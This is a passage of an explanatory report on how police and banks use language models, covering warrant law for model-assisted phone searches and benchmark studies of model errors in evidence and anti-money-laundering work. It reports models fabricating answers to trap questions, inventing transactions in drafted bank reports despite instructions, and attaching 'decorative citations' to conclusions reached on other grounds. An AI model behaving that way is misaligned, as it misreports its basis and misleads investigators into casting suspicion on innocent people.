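In the United States, the main threshold is the warrant. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to be based on probable cause and to describe "particularly" the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The amendment was meant to end the general warrants of the colonial period, which let officials search wherever they liked for anything incriminating. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of a person they have arrested.

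Phones make the second requirement hard to apply. Federal rules allow officers to copy a whole device and look through it later, so the copy contains far more than the warrant describes. The warrant's limit then depends on what officers search for in the copy. In *People v. Hughes* (2020), Michigan police had a warrant to search a man's phone data for evidence of drug dealing. They later searched the same data for evidence of an armed robbery. Michigan's Supreme Court held that the robbery search went beyond the warrant, even though the police already had the data.

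The same reasoning could apply to a question typed into a model. If the warrant covers a burglary on Thursday, "who discussed the shop?" is probably within it, and "what crimes does this phone reveal?" is not. Nectar flagged almost 120 possible crimes in the British cash-machine case. If US police asked for such a list under a warrant for one offence, a defence lawyer could argue that they had turned the warrant into a general one. Prosecutors would reply that officers may often use evidence of another crime if they come across it during a lawful search. That reply is weaker if the officers told the software to look for evidence of other crimes.

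A model could also make a search less intrusive. A detective who scrolls through a phone sees medical messages and family photographs while looking for evidence, whereas a model could process them and show the detective only the messages about the shop. This would protect privacy if the software enforced the limits of the warrant and the detective could not ask a wider question. But preparing the messages for retrieval might itself count as a search of every one of them.

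Courts have faced a similar question about geofence warrants, which order a company to identify phones that were near a crime. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and police obtained a warrant for Google's records of devices within 150 metres over one hour. Google returned anonymous data on 19 users. Police narrowed the list in two further steps and obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's. A federal trial judge ruled in 2022 that the police had lacked probable cause to search the data of everyone in the area, but admitted the evidence because the detective had acted in good faith. In April 2025 an appeals court upheld that result in a single sentence, but its judges disagreed about whether a search had taken place.

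Another federal appeals court went further in 2024, holding in *United States v. Smith* that geofence warrants are general warrants because Google had to search 592 million accounts to find the relevant few. That court, too, admitted the evidence on good-faith grounds. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review *Chatrie*, so these rulings are useful for their reasoning, not as settled law. Under the reasoning in *Smith*, a search of everyone's records is too broad even if the police see only a few of them. Using a model to search a bulk archive for suspects would have the same problem.

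Bank records have less protection because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no Fourth Amendment right in records that their bank keeps. Congress later added some statutory limits, but a bank can still analyse its customers' payments with a model and report suspicions to the government without a warrant. A legal threshold for that kind of analysis would have to come from legislation.

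### What a ban would cost

Gibson's case is weaker support for a ban than it first appears, because the officer could have committed the same fault by writing a tear-jerking statement by hand. The law could instead forbid officers to add anything to a statement that the witness did not say, whatever tool they use. The officer's written instructions to Copilot also helped to expose what happened, because they revealed the officer's purpose. Exaggerating by hand would probably have left no such record. But software lets one officer produce persuasive statements in many cases with very little effort.

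A ban could also push officers towards tools that their force does not control. Daily News reports that Gloucestershire police dismissed a staff member who had repeatedly bypassed security restrictions to use chatbots for police work. If officers use a personal account, the force may have no record to disclose. Approving a tool does not guarantee compliance either. The Derbyshire misconduct inquiry concerns a tool that the force had approved with conditions. A ban on chatbots would not have prevented the false citation in the boy's case if, as the Guardian understood, it came from an ordinary internet search. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, and some users may not realise that a model wrote those answers.

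The most serious drawback of stopping these uses is that police would leave some material unread. Derbyshire's policing boss said in September that the county's cash-strapped force had "no choice" but to use AI to meet demand, as Bisknell (2026) reports in *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI*. A threshold based on the seriousness of the crime would have the same effect in investigations of lesser offences. If police could use models only to protect life, limb or liberty, they could not have used Nectar on the phones of a gang that stole from cash machines, and human translators would have had to translate more than 100,000 messages.

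How much a rule would hinder investigations depends on what it forbids. A ban on AI-written witness statements would not prevent police from searching or translating messages. A rule that limited questions to the offence in the warrant would still let detectives in a burglary case search six seized phones for evidence of the burglary. The hardest cases are searches that begin with no suspect, because the police cannot say in advance whose records they need, and most of the people whose records they search will be innocent.

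## How often models err when reading long records

How strict the rules on language models need to be depends partly on how often the models are wrong. A model can misuse a record in at least five ways, and testers have to count each differently, so no single "hallucination rate" can measure how often models err. The table illustrates the five errors with a made-up example, the message "you bring the tools on Thursday".

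| Error | Example | How testers can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The answer places the meeting in Luton, which no record mentions | Ask about things the records do not contain, and count the specific answers |
| Misreading | Thursday becomes Tuesday | Compare the answer with the record |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the leaking boiler | Start from a known list of relevant records, or read a sample of what the model passed over |
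| Wrong linkage | The answer gives the sender somebody else's bank account | Compare the proposed links with known ones |
| Overstatement | "Tools" becomes "burglary tools" | Judge whether the evidence supports the wording |

The most important error to check for depends on the tool's output. If a tool only points to records, the main danger is that it will miss relevant ones. If it extracts phone numbers or e-mail addresses, the main danger is that it will misread them. For a claim that someone controls an account, the main danger is linking the account to the wrong person, and for a conclusion about intent, it is overstating the evidence. A summary can both leave out information and add information that is not in the records.

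A program can count the first four kinds of error if the testers know the right answers. A person or a machine has to judge whether a claim is overstated, so figures for overstatement are less reliable.

### Questions about people who do not exist

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) is the largest study of fabrication. It put questions to 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tests processed 172 billion tokens.

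Roig (2025) had described the method a few months earlier in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. Roig first fills a database with invented facts, such as who rents which property from whom and at what price. Templates then turn the facts into documents, such as leases, that vary in style and layout but agree with one another. Most testers instead collect documents and then pay people to find the facts in them. Because Roig's database holds every right answer, a program can mark the models' answers without help from a person or another model. No model can have seen the documents in training, because they did not exist then.

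Some questions are about a fact in one document. Others require the model to combine several documents, for instance to add up all the rent that one landlord receives in a given month. The rest are trap questions about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail missing from a particular document. The model should respond to these that the documents do not contain the answer, and the fabrication rate is the share of trap questions to which it gives a specific answer instead.

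Roig repeated the tests with 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens of documents, or about 1,600, 6,400 and 10,000 messages at twenty tokens each.

| Length in tokens | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35 | 1.19 per cent (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 | 26 | 3.19 per cent (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 | 11 | 10.25 per cent (Qwen3 Next) | 0 |

These are best-case figures, because Roig reports each model's results at the settings that made it fabricate least. The median model did far worse, inventing an answer to about one trap question in four even at the shortest length.

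The jump to 10 per cent at the longest length is partly due to which models were tested. Roig left out models that were not built for that much text, including GLM 4.5. Only two of the seven models that had stayed below 10 per cent at 32,000 tokens were still in the test at 200,000. The rate for Qwen3 Next rose from 7 to 8 to 10 per cent as the text got longer, while the rate for GLM 4.6 rose from 7 to almost 14 and then to 70 per cent. That increase could not have been predicted from GLM 4.6's results at the shortest length, so a police force would need to test a model at the length it intends to use.

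Many developers set a model's "temperature" to zero for factual work, so that it always picks the most probable next token. This reduces randomness but does not prevent fabrication. In slightly more than half of Roig's 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, a higher temperature produced fewer fabrications. At zero, some models were also more likely to repeat themselves endlessly when the documents were long. One small Llama model did this on 14 per cent of questions at 128,000 tokens.

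The rate of 1.19 per cent applies only to trap questions, so the number of invented answers depends on how many of those a detective asks. The risk is greatest for innocent people, because more of the questions asked about them are trap questions. Suppose a detective asks a model 100 questions about drugs, weapons and stolen goods, based on the contents of a phone whose owner has had nothing to do with any of them. Nearly all 100 are trap questions. At the best rate in the study, the model would invent about one incriminating answer, and at the median rate about 25. If the phone belonged to an active drug dealer, many of the same questions would have true answers, and the model would have fewer chances to invent one.

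Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Roig tested none of the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which include the strongest models. The tests took place around the end of 2025, so they cover no later models, and all the documents were in English. The results still have some bearing on police work, because a force that does not want to send evidence to an outside supplier can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Roig argues that a system that cannot extract known facts from tidy artificial documents will fail on real ones, but accepts that success on the artificial ones does not guarantee success elsewhere.

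### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Roig found that a model's ability to find facts in a document is largely separate from its ability to avoid making them up. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91 and 90 per cent of the questions whose answers were in a document. On the trap questions, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers 3 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 50 per cent of the time.

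To answer a question about a landlord's rent, a model needs to find one matching passage. To say that the landlord does not appear, it has to conclude that nothing in the whole text matches, and then avoid giving the kind of answer that usually follows such a question. Developers can train models to report absences in this way, and some apparently put more effort into it than others, because a model's family predicted its fabrication rate better than its size did. A test that contains only answerable questions cannot detect this difference and may even reward guessing.

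A model can also be good at recognising unanswerable questions but answer few questions correctly overall. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test by researchers at Wuhan University and Microsoft, has 1,519 questions about annual reports, regulations, clinical guidelines and similar documents. When GPT-5.2 read the pages as images, it correctly declined to answer 88 per cent of the questions that the documents could not settle, but it got only 23 per cent of all the questions right. A high score on unanswerable questions does not by itself show that a model is useful to a detective, because a model that declined every question would score 100 per cent on them.

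The software around a model can also make it more likely to guess. GPT-5.4 recognised 71 per cent of the unanswerable questions when it read the documents' text directly. The figure fell to 22 per cent when the researchers ran the same model inside MDocAgent, a system that first retrieves the pages that look most relevant, and to 61 per cent inside SimpleDoc, another retrieval system. The researchers suggest that partly relevant pages make a model more likely to answer when it should not. Tools for large archives depend on retrieval, so a supplier's claim about the underlying model is weak evidence of how often the finished product invents things.

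### Length matters less than where the evidence lies

Newer models can almost always find a planted fact in a very long text. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two related facts among thousands of unrelated sentences and asked a question that needed both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly at least 98 per cent of the time at every length up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The filler sentences looked nothing like the planted facts, which made the facts easier to spot.

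Real documents are harder. The median document set in *XL-DocBench* is 211 pages long, and the longest is 2,303 pages. The best system, SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4, answered 44 per cent of the questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6, reading the text directly, answered just under 40 per cent. The researchers removed the easier questions, so these scores understate how well the systems do on ordinary ones. The models date from early 2026. Nearly three-quarters of the questions needed evidence from more than one page, and the systems did worst when they had to keep track of a whole set of items. No system got more than 31 per cent right on questions that asked for complete coverage, which an investigator also needs when asking "Who else knew about the transfer?"

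Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tried to separate length from other causes of difficulty, using 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measured three properties of each question:

- Scope is the share of the text that the evidence takes up.
- Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first piece of evidence and the last.
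- Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of reasoning from the evidence to the answer, where each step depends on the one before.

Suppose an archive of 100,000 tokens contains the message about the tools and an earlier message about a leaking boiler, each twenty tokens long. The scope is 40 ÷ 100,000, or 0.04 per cent, wherever the messages are. The dispersion is zero if they are next to each other and about 0.8 if some 80,000 tokens of other conversation separate them. The depth is two steps in both cases, because a model has to find the two messages and then see that one explains the other.

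Qin and colleagues tested four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They compared questions a quarter of the way up the range for scope, length, depth or dispersion with questions three-quarters of the way up. Scores at the higher point were lower by about 2.1 percentage points for scope, 1.7 for length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. Extra length lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was scattered and by 1.1 when it was close together. These average effects are fairly small, and one did not hold for every model, since Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better on questions with greater scope. However, questions with both broad and scattered evidence scored 6.5 points below those with neither.

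The evidence for an innocent explanation is often scattered across a phone. For example, a suspicious message about tools may be explained by a leaking boiler mentioned weeks earlier, perhaps in a conversation with a different person.

Messages that nearly match the question also cause errors. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models about 26,000 random words and asked for the one run of five words that was in alphabetical order. Allowed to reason at length, Claude Opus 4.6 found it 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then scattered eight other runs through the list, each in order except for one swapped pair, and the success rate fell to 1 per cent. When they placed the same eight runs close to the right one, it rose to 98 per cent.

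Detectives do not need to find words in alphabetical order, and the failures were mostly harmless because the models ran out of output allowance before reaching an answer. With words from real documents in their original order, the scattered near-misses reduced Opus's score only from 61 to 49 per cent. Still, a builder's phone may hold fifty similar messages about bringing tools somewhere on some day, and tests that hide one odd sentence in irrelevant text do not measure how well a model can tell such messages apart.

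### Records that the search never returns

When a search tool selects the passages a model will read, it can leave out facts the model needs. In a second experiment, Banerjee and colleagues used 609 news articles and questions that each needed between two and four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 6,296 passages and had a standard search tool return the ten that best matched each question. The ten passages included at least one of the necessary facts for 82 per cent of the questions, but all of the necessary facts for only 19 per cent.

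In a pilot with 50 of the questions, GPT-5 answered 60 per cent correctly from the ten retrieved passages. When the researchers instead gave it every article it needed, along with twenty irrelevant ones, it answered 86 per cent correctly. The comparison favours the second method, since somebody had already found the right articles, but it shows how much of the error came from the search. The researchers did not try more elaborate search methods, which might have found more of the relevant material.

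Checking the citations would not reveal such a gap, because the records the search did return are genuine. Citations can also be incomplete even when the model has read all the evidence. In another of the team's tests, each text contained a main fact and a supporting one. Gemini 3 Flash cited each more than 99 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main fact in 65 per cent of cases and the supporting one in 21 per cent. An officer who opened just the lines Claude cited would often have seen only half the basis for its answer.

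The same study found that many models do worse when a text contradicts general knowledge. This could matter if a phone's owner gives ordinary words a private meaning. For example, if two friends call their band's amplifiers "bricks" and a message from March explains the nickname, the model has to use that explanation instead of the word's meaning in drug slang.

### Working out what people meant

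Most of these tests cover facts, but investigators also want to know what people meant, who agreed with whom and when a plan changed. Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2026), in *LongSocialBench*, tested models on questions of this kind, using 94 complete discussions from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and Reddit. Twenty people wrote 1,462 questions, each with four possible answers. A second person answered each question without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any question on which the writer and the second person still disagreed.

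Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 18 models, choosing the right answer 63.0 per cent of the time when told to eliminate the wrong options first. The 18 models averaged 43.9 per cent and five human readers averaged 72.4 per cent. Random guessing would produce 25 per cent.

Careful human readers missed more than a quarter of the questions even with the whole discussion in front of them, so a detective can misread a chat too. The test does not show that people would do better than models on a seized phone, where they rarely have time to read everything.

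Liu and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors. Longer discussions were only slightly harder, so length explained little. When the models were shown the relevant part of the discussion, the average rose from 43.9 to 55.0 per cent. Difficulty finding the evidence therefore explained some of the errors, but many remained.

They examined that remainder by testing Claude Opus 4.7 on 510 of the questions, on which it scored 63 per cent without help. Showing it the right part of the discussion raised its score to 67 per cent, while instead telling it how to classify each comment, for example as agreeing or disagreeing with a proposal, raised it to 81 per cent. With both kinds of help it scored 99 per cent. The model could count and compare almost perfectly once told what each comment meant, so its main weakness was interpreting the comments. A model has to make the same kind of interpretation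 when it treats a message such as "bring the tools" as evidence of a burglary.

Strangers debating in public explain themselves more fully than friends texting each other. Private messages depend on shared history, voice notes and things said in person, so they may well be harder to interpret. However, the questions in this test were unusually intricate, and a detective's questions may be simpler.

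Searching for individual comments often made the models' answers worse. A search can return a reply such as "yes, do it" but miss the remark it answers, and the reply is hard to interpret without it. Methods that kept whole branches of a conversation together did better. A tool for seized phones should likewise retrieve conversations rather than single messages.

### Conclusions that go further than the evidence

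A model can find the right records, understand them and still claim more than they support. The clearest measurements of overstatement come from accident investigation, where official reports often conclude that nobody could determine the cause. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, turned such reports into case files. Each model received a short brief and a list of evidence items with neutral titles. It could request items over up to fifteen rounds, then had to either close the case with a cause or leave it open and name what was missing.

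One file concerned a small aircraft that twice failed to climb and hit trees on its third attempt. A later test found one weak cylinder in the engine, but the test was unsupervised and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the mechanical cause could not be determined, but closed the case anyway. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, treated the weak cylinder as proof of a serious engine defect.

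The main results come from 64 cases about aircraft, ships, railways, chemical plants and vehicle defects. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause in 84 per cent of them, but 91 per cent of its answers stated as fact something that the evidence only suggested. It named the right cause without overstating the evidence in 9 per cent of cases. It also reached a conclusion in 17 of the 41 cases in which the official investigators had reached none.

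GPT-6 Sol was more cautious. The table compares both models with a crude rule that ignores the evidence and guesses from the type of investigation. The rule guesses that US aviation and vehicle-defect cases ended without a cause and that the others ended with one, because that is how each group usually ended in the collection.

| | Closed, of 23 cases with an official cause | Left open, of 41 undetermined cases | Average of the two rates |
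|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 24 | 79 per cent |
| GPT-6 Sol | 18 | 35 | 82 per cent |
| Guessing from the type of investigation | 18 | 36 | 83 per cent |

The crude rule beat both models. The models still did better than chance at telling cases apart within a single type of investigation, so they were not simply following the rule. But the result points to a risk in testing models on old criminal cases. If most of the drug files in the test ended in conviction, a model could score well by assuming guilt whenever it saw a drug file.

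GPT-6 Sol also wrote the example investigations that the researchers used for training, and it was the main judge of whether answers named the right cause and whether they overstated. The 84 and 91 per cent figures depend on its judgement, but the counts in the table do not, because they come from the official findings (and, for the crude rule, from simple arithmetic). A model may rate answers that resemble its own more highly, so Bi and colleagues repeated the judging with Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.7. The judge also assessed each answer as a whole, so one overconfident sentence may have been enough for an otherwise careful answer to count as overstated.

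A further experiment tested whether the models' decisions depended on the evidence. The researchers took cases with a known cause and made one set without the items the conclusion depended on, and another set without the same number of other items. A careful investigator should close far fewer cases in the first set. Gemini's closure rate was only 7 percentage points lower in that set. Some of the removed facts may have remained elsewhere in the file, but that cannot fully explain the small difference, because the closure rate of a small model the researchers had trained for the task was 26 points lower.

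That training also cut the small model's overstatement from 97 to 35 per cent, so developers can reduce the fault. But it also led the model to close fewer than half of the cases that had a known cause. After a second round of training, the model closed most of the cases it had missed, but its decisions followed the evidence less closely.

In a criminal investigation, leaving a case open is like concluding that the messages do not show who planned the transfer. Accident investigators routinely publish inconclusive findings of this kind, which gave the researchers a benchmark. But police files rarely contain an official statement that the evidence was insufficient to decide what a message meant.

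### Tests on phone data

Very few studies use data like that found on a seized phone. Khatiwala and colleagues ran a language model on 2,000 rows from the phone image described earlier and compared the results with the published solutions to a Cellebrite forensics competition. The model extracted 42 items of possible evidence, such as names, addresses and messages, of which 40 were correct. After the researchers merged items from the same row, 24 of 26 records were correct. They then graphed 72 connections between the items, of which 68 were accurate.

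The paper's summary reports over 95 per cent accuracy, or 40 out of 42. With so few items, the true figure could plausibly be between about 84 and 99 per cent. The paper also reports the same fraction as three differently named measures, which makes the evidence look broader than it is.

The paper also reports recall of 100 per cent, meaning that the model found every relevant item, but the researchers assumed this rather than measuring it. They entered zero for missed items in the formula and got 40 ÷ (40 + 0). Recall would have been 80 per cent if the model had missed ten items, and 50 per cent if it had missed forty. A defence lawyer would most want to know the true recall, because the items missed on a real phone might include the one that clears the owner.

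The model also rated its confidence in each item from 1 to 10, and the researchers' system discarded anything below 5. This filter helps only if the model gives its errors lower scores. In the paper's example, the e-mail address that lost two letters received a 10. If that was a real error and not a misprint, it would have passed the filter and been rated among the most reliable items on the phone. The instructions to correct inconsistencies and make values readable may have contributed. They are sensible for a garbled timestamp, but an e-mail address has to stay exactly as it is, however odd it looks, and ordinary software can copy one without any risk of changing it.

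The Korean test on more than 140,000 messages from drug investigations comes closer to real police work. Messages from seized phones contain slang, misspellings and half-finished exchanges that documents made from templates lack. But somebody has to decide which messages concern drugs, and where people disagree, the model's score depends on whose judgment is treated as correct. Messages about drugs are also probably much more common on phones from drug investigations than on other people's phones. A model that did well on the investigated phones could still raise many false alarms on other phones, because when few messages concern drugs, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. This problem is even greater with bank customers.

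None of these studies measured error rates in live criminal cases. In a live case, nobody has a list of right answers, the detective chooses the questions with a suspect already in mind, and colleagues may catch some of the model's errors and repeat others. The errors nobody catches matter more to an accused person than the model's error rate on a test. A police force could start measuring them in finished cases by counting how many of a tool's suggestions officers later confirmed from other evidence, how many they disproved and how many nobody followed up. The police who used Nectar on the cash-machine gang's phones could do this for the nearly 120 possible crimes it flagged.

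## Errors in financial data and the arithmetic of rare crimes

Bank records are tidier than phone messages, but a bank is looking for a few criminals among millions of customers. Even a small error rate can therefore cast suspicion on thousands of innocent people, and the law usually forbids the bank from telling them.

### From a bank alert to an investigator's lead

US regulations require every bank to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury (eCFR, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*). An analyst reviews each alert and can escalate it for a fuller investigation. If the bank still suspects a crime after that, it files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) says the bank has 30 days to file from when it first detects the activity, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The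 report gives the subject's details and a narrative of who did what, when, where and how.

Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that law enforcement agencies can search. Some reports start an investigation, while others matter only when an investigator later searches for a name. Either way, the investigator may not know whether a person or a model wrote the bank's narrative.

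Language models now help at several stages of financial investigations. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that AI agents halve the time its staff need to research fraud, sanctions and laundering alerts, as Crosman (2026) reports in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*. That figure does not measure accuracy. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) proposes a system that links each flagged transaction to the relevant regulations and writes a justification for the compliance officer.

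Models can also draft the report. Naik and colleagues first gave raw case data to GPT-4 and Claude 3, both now old models. They handled simple cases, but in cases with several subjects and long transaction histories they invented interactions and transactions, even when told not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took up the time the models had saved. The team then divided the work among specialised agents, including one that checks the draft, and left the final version to a human investigator.

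Once the bank has filed a suspicious activity report, it "may not notify any person involved in the transaction", according to the statute quoted in Jimerson Firm's *Why and what are banks prohibited from disclosing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2012). The ban also covers any information that would reveal that the report exists. Government officials may disclose a report only to fulfil their official duties, according to FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010). FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited* explains that money transfer firms and similar businesses must refuse to produce a report even under subpoena, unless FinCEN, a regulator or a law enforcement agency demands it.

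This secrecy has a good reason, since a launderer who learned of a report could move the money. But it also means an innocent customer can see his bank statements and never learn what a model inferred from them. If the model has confused him with somebody of the same name, he cannot point this out. Unless the case reaches court, only the bank or the investigator can correct the mistake, so it matters how well they can spot one.

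### Tracing stolen money in 24 real cases

The most realistic test of a model on financial records uses cryptocurrency, because its records are public. Ethereum is a shared ledger that shows transfers between addresses but not who controls the addresses. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 incidents from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million transfers in total. An AI agent starts with a few known transfers, looks up others, chooses which addresses to follow and submits a list of the transfers it classifies as relevant. The researchers compared these lists with labels from two earlier studies of the same incidents.

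GPT-6 Astra investigated each case once. On average, 81 per cent of the transfers it submitted were labelled as laundering, and it found 60 per cent of all transfers with that label. In half the cases, at least 95 per cent of the transfers it submitted were correct. This is a strong result for work that people still do largely by hand, but performance varied widely from case to case.

| Case | Transfers in the file | Labelled as laundering | Submitted by the agent | Share of submissions that was correct | Share of laundering found |
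|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Forged | 3,911 | 1,090 | 712 | 100 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Bybit | 2,616,736 | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Bitpoint | 7,439 | 52 | 648 | 8 per cent | 94 per cent |
| ATO | 334 | 51 | 333 | 15 per cent | 100 per cent |

In the Bybit case, nearly everything the agent submitted was right, but it stopped after exploring a tiny part of the network. In the ATO case, it found all the laundering, but only because it submitted all but one of the transfers in the file. Identifying addresses is closer to naming suspects, and the agent did worse at it. Under 1 per cent of the addresses in its ATO submission and just over 1 per cent in its Bitpoint submission belonged to the labelled laundering network. An investigator who treated every address on those lists as suspect would have pursued about 140 other addresses for each correct one in the ATO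 case and about 85 in the Bitpoint case.

Some of the unlabelled transfers may be connected to the crimes, because the labels depend on how far earlier researchers traced the money. The figures for missed transfers may also overstate how serious the omissions are. In one case the agent saw 193 relevant transfers that it did not submit, but 192 of them had moved no money. The omissions in the BadgerDAO case are more troubling, because the agent's searches returned all 189 relevant transfers and it submitted only one.

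A new investigation has no labels, so the investigator cannot tell whether the tool's list resembles the Vulcan Forged result or the Bitpoint one. The size of the list relative to the file would reveal the ATO failure, but only if the tool reports how many transfers it examined.

### How a valid citation can accompany a wrong conclusion

Suppose the man with the leaking boiler receives £2,000 from his sister on Friday and sends £1,950 to a heating supplier an hour later. Money that leaves an account soon after it arrives is a typical sign of a money mule, a person whose account criminals use to pass on stolen funds. A model labels him as probably a mule, citing both payments with the correct amounts and times, along with the bank's own guidance on mule accounts. The conclusion is wrong even though every citation is valid, because the cited records don't show why the money moved so quickly.

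In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) assessed citations and conclusions separately. Their system gathers evidence about an alert, and a language model then recommends dismissing it, monitoring the customer or escalating the case. The model must cite its evidence and list any evidence that is missing or contradicts its conclusion. A program rejects invented citations and figures that do not match the records. The researchers tested the system on synthetic alerts, mainly from a collection modelled on a Danish bank's data.

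Two of their measures concern the explanation:

- Citation validity, the share of citations that point to a record the model was actually given, was 0.98.
- Evidence support, the share of sentences whose cited records contain the names and figures mentioned, was 0.88.

The decisions were much less reliable. Only 53 per cent of the alerts that the system escalated were truly suspicious, and it escalated 75 per cent of all the truly suspicious alerts. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.62. A bank could therefore truthfully advertise the 98 per cent figure even though nearly half of the system's escalations were wrong.

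The system still outscored simple rules (0.29), the best conventional machine learning method (0.56) and a language model without the retrieved evidence (0.41). Because the alerts were synthetic and the paper does not name its language models, the exact scores may not carry over to a real bank. The gap between citation quality and decision quality would probably appear there too, because checking that a record exists is much easier than checking what it means.

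Torres and colleagues also tested for what they call "decorative citations", which a model attaches to a decision it has reached on other grounds. They removed an important piece of cited evidence and ran the model again. If the explanation was genuine, the model should have stopped citing that item and changed its reasoning or recommendation. It did so 76 per cent of the time.

### When the model explains somebody else's decision

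*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Conventional machine learning scores customers on 280 measures, such as how recently they opened an account, and another program calculates how much each measure contributed to the score. The language model then turns the ten largest contributions into a short summary for the analyst, but does not choose whom to flag.

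The researchers compared three open-weight models on 20 alerts about confirmed mules. Evaluators who did not know which model had written each explanation rated its factual accuracy from 1 to 5. The models averaged 4.2, 3.7 and 2.6, and the bank adopted the highest-rated one. A common error was to exaggerate how much a measure had contributed to the alert, occasionally by a factor of ten. This error did not affect the sums of money reported, but it could have led an analyst to mistake a minor detail for the main reason for suspicion.

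All 20 customers were money mules, so the test could not show what the models would write about an innocent person. The bank instructs the models to give "potential suspicious patterns or red flags" that explain the score. A model that follows these instructions will build a case against anyone the scoring system has flagged, even someone innocent. The triage system at least had to look for evidence that pointed away from guilt.

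One of the published examples may contain a mistake. The model wrote that "the entity" had been around for over 32 years and suggested that somebody might be using established accounts for crime. It had probably misread the customer's age, which influences the scores more than any other of the bank's 280 measures. The analyst confirmed the customer as a mule, which may well have been right, but the explanation on file would still mislead an investigator.

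### A safety test that passed because of an error

Banks also compare their customers with official lists of people under sanctions. Most of the resulting alerts are false, because many people share a name with somebody on a list. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works for a Turkish bank, tested whether three open-weight models could clear these alerts safely. Huyut created 12,200 synthetic customers, 1,200 of them based on people from the British and EU lists. The test's written policy allowed a model to clear an alert only if the customer's date of birth conflicted with every listed date or the name was clearly different. Small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts.

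The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 for a fuller review, while a simple rule that compared dates of birth sent 24.4. But the models cleared between 1.5 and 2.2 per cent of the listed people who had triggered an alert. All three models passed a safety test that Huyut had registered in advance, which required a model's miss rate to be no more than two percentage points worse than the rule's.

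Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed 1.8 per cent of the listed people, though it was designed to miss none. The program that created the customers had given 21 listed people dates of birth that really did conflict with the list. The rule correctly cleared them under the policy, but the scoring counted this as a failure and counted it as a success when models wrongly escalated such customers. Without those 21 people, the rule missed nobody, the models missed between 1.6 and 2.2 per cent, and no model passed.

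A version of Qwen had 24 remaining misses. In 17 of them, it classified the name and date as compatible with the list, which should have led it to escalate the alert, but it cleared the customer instead. A reviewer who read only its reasons would not have found the error.

Huyut concludes that a rule should compare the dates, because it does so without error, and that people should review the alerts a model clears rather than those it escalates. The largest failure was in ordinary name matching, before any language model was involved. The matching found only 69 per cent of the listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, so the rest never produced an alert.

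### What share of the flagged accounts is criminal

None of these error rates tells an investigator how likely it is that a particular flagged customer is a criminal. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct:

Positive predictive value = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

The chance that a flagged account is used by criminals depends on how common the crime is as well as how accurate the detection system is. Suppose a bank has 10 million accounts, and criminals use 1,000 of them. The bank's system catches 90 per cent of the criminal accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others.

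- True flags: 90 per cent of 1,000 = 900
- False flags: 0.1 per cent of 9,999,000 = 9,999
- Positive predictive value: 900 ÷ 10,899 = about 8 per cent

The system correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent customers, yet 11 out of every 12 people it flags are innocent. If the same system examined 10,000 accounts of which 1,000 were criminal, it would wrongly flag only 9, and 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. A test in which one account in ten is criminal can therefore make a system look far more reliable than it would be across a whole bank.

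A bank can raise the percentage of flagged accounts that belong to criminals by flagging only the most suspicious ones, but it will then miss more criminals. OCBC scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and its analysts review about 100 of them. They confirmed 89 per cent of those as money mules. In the bank's tests, about one in five known mules scored too low to reach an analyst.

The other way is to have a reviewer check the flags. Suppose the reviewer passes on 90 per cent of the true flags, or 810 accounts. The result then depends on how many false flags the reviewer also passes on.

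| Stage | Criminal accounts | Innocent accounts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
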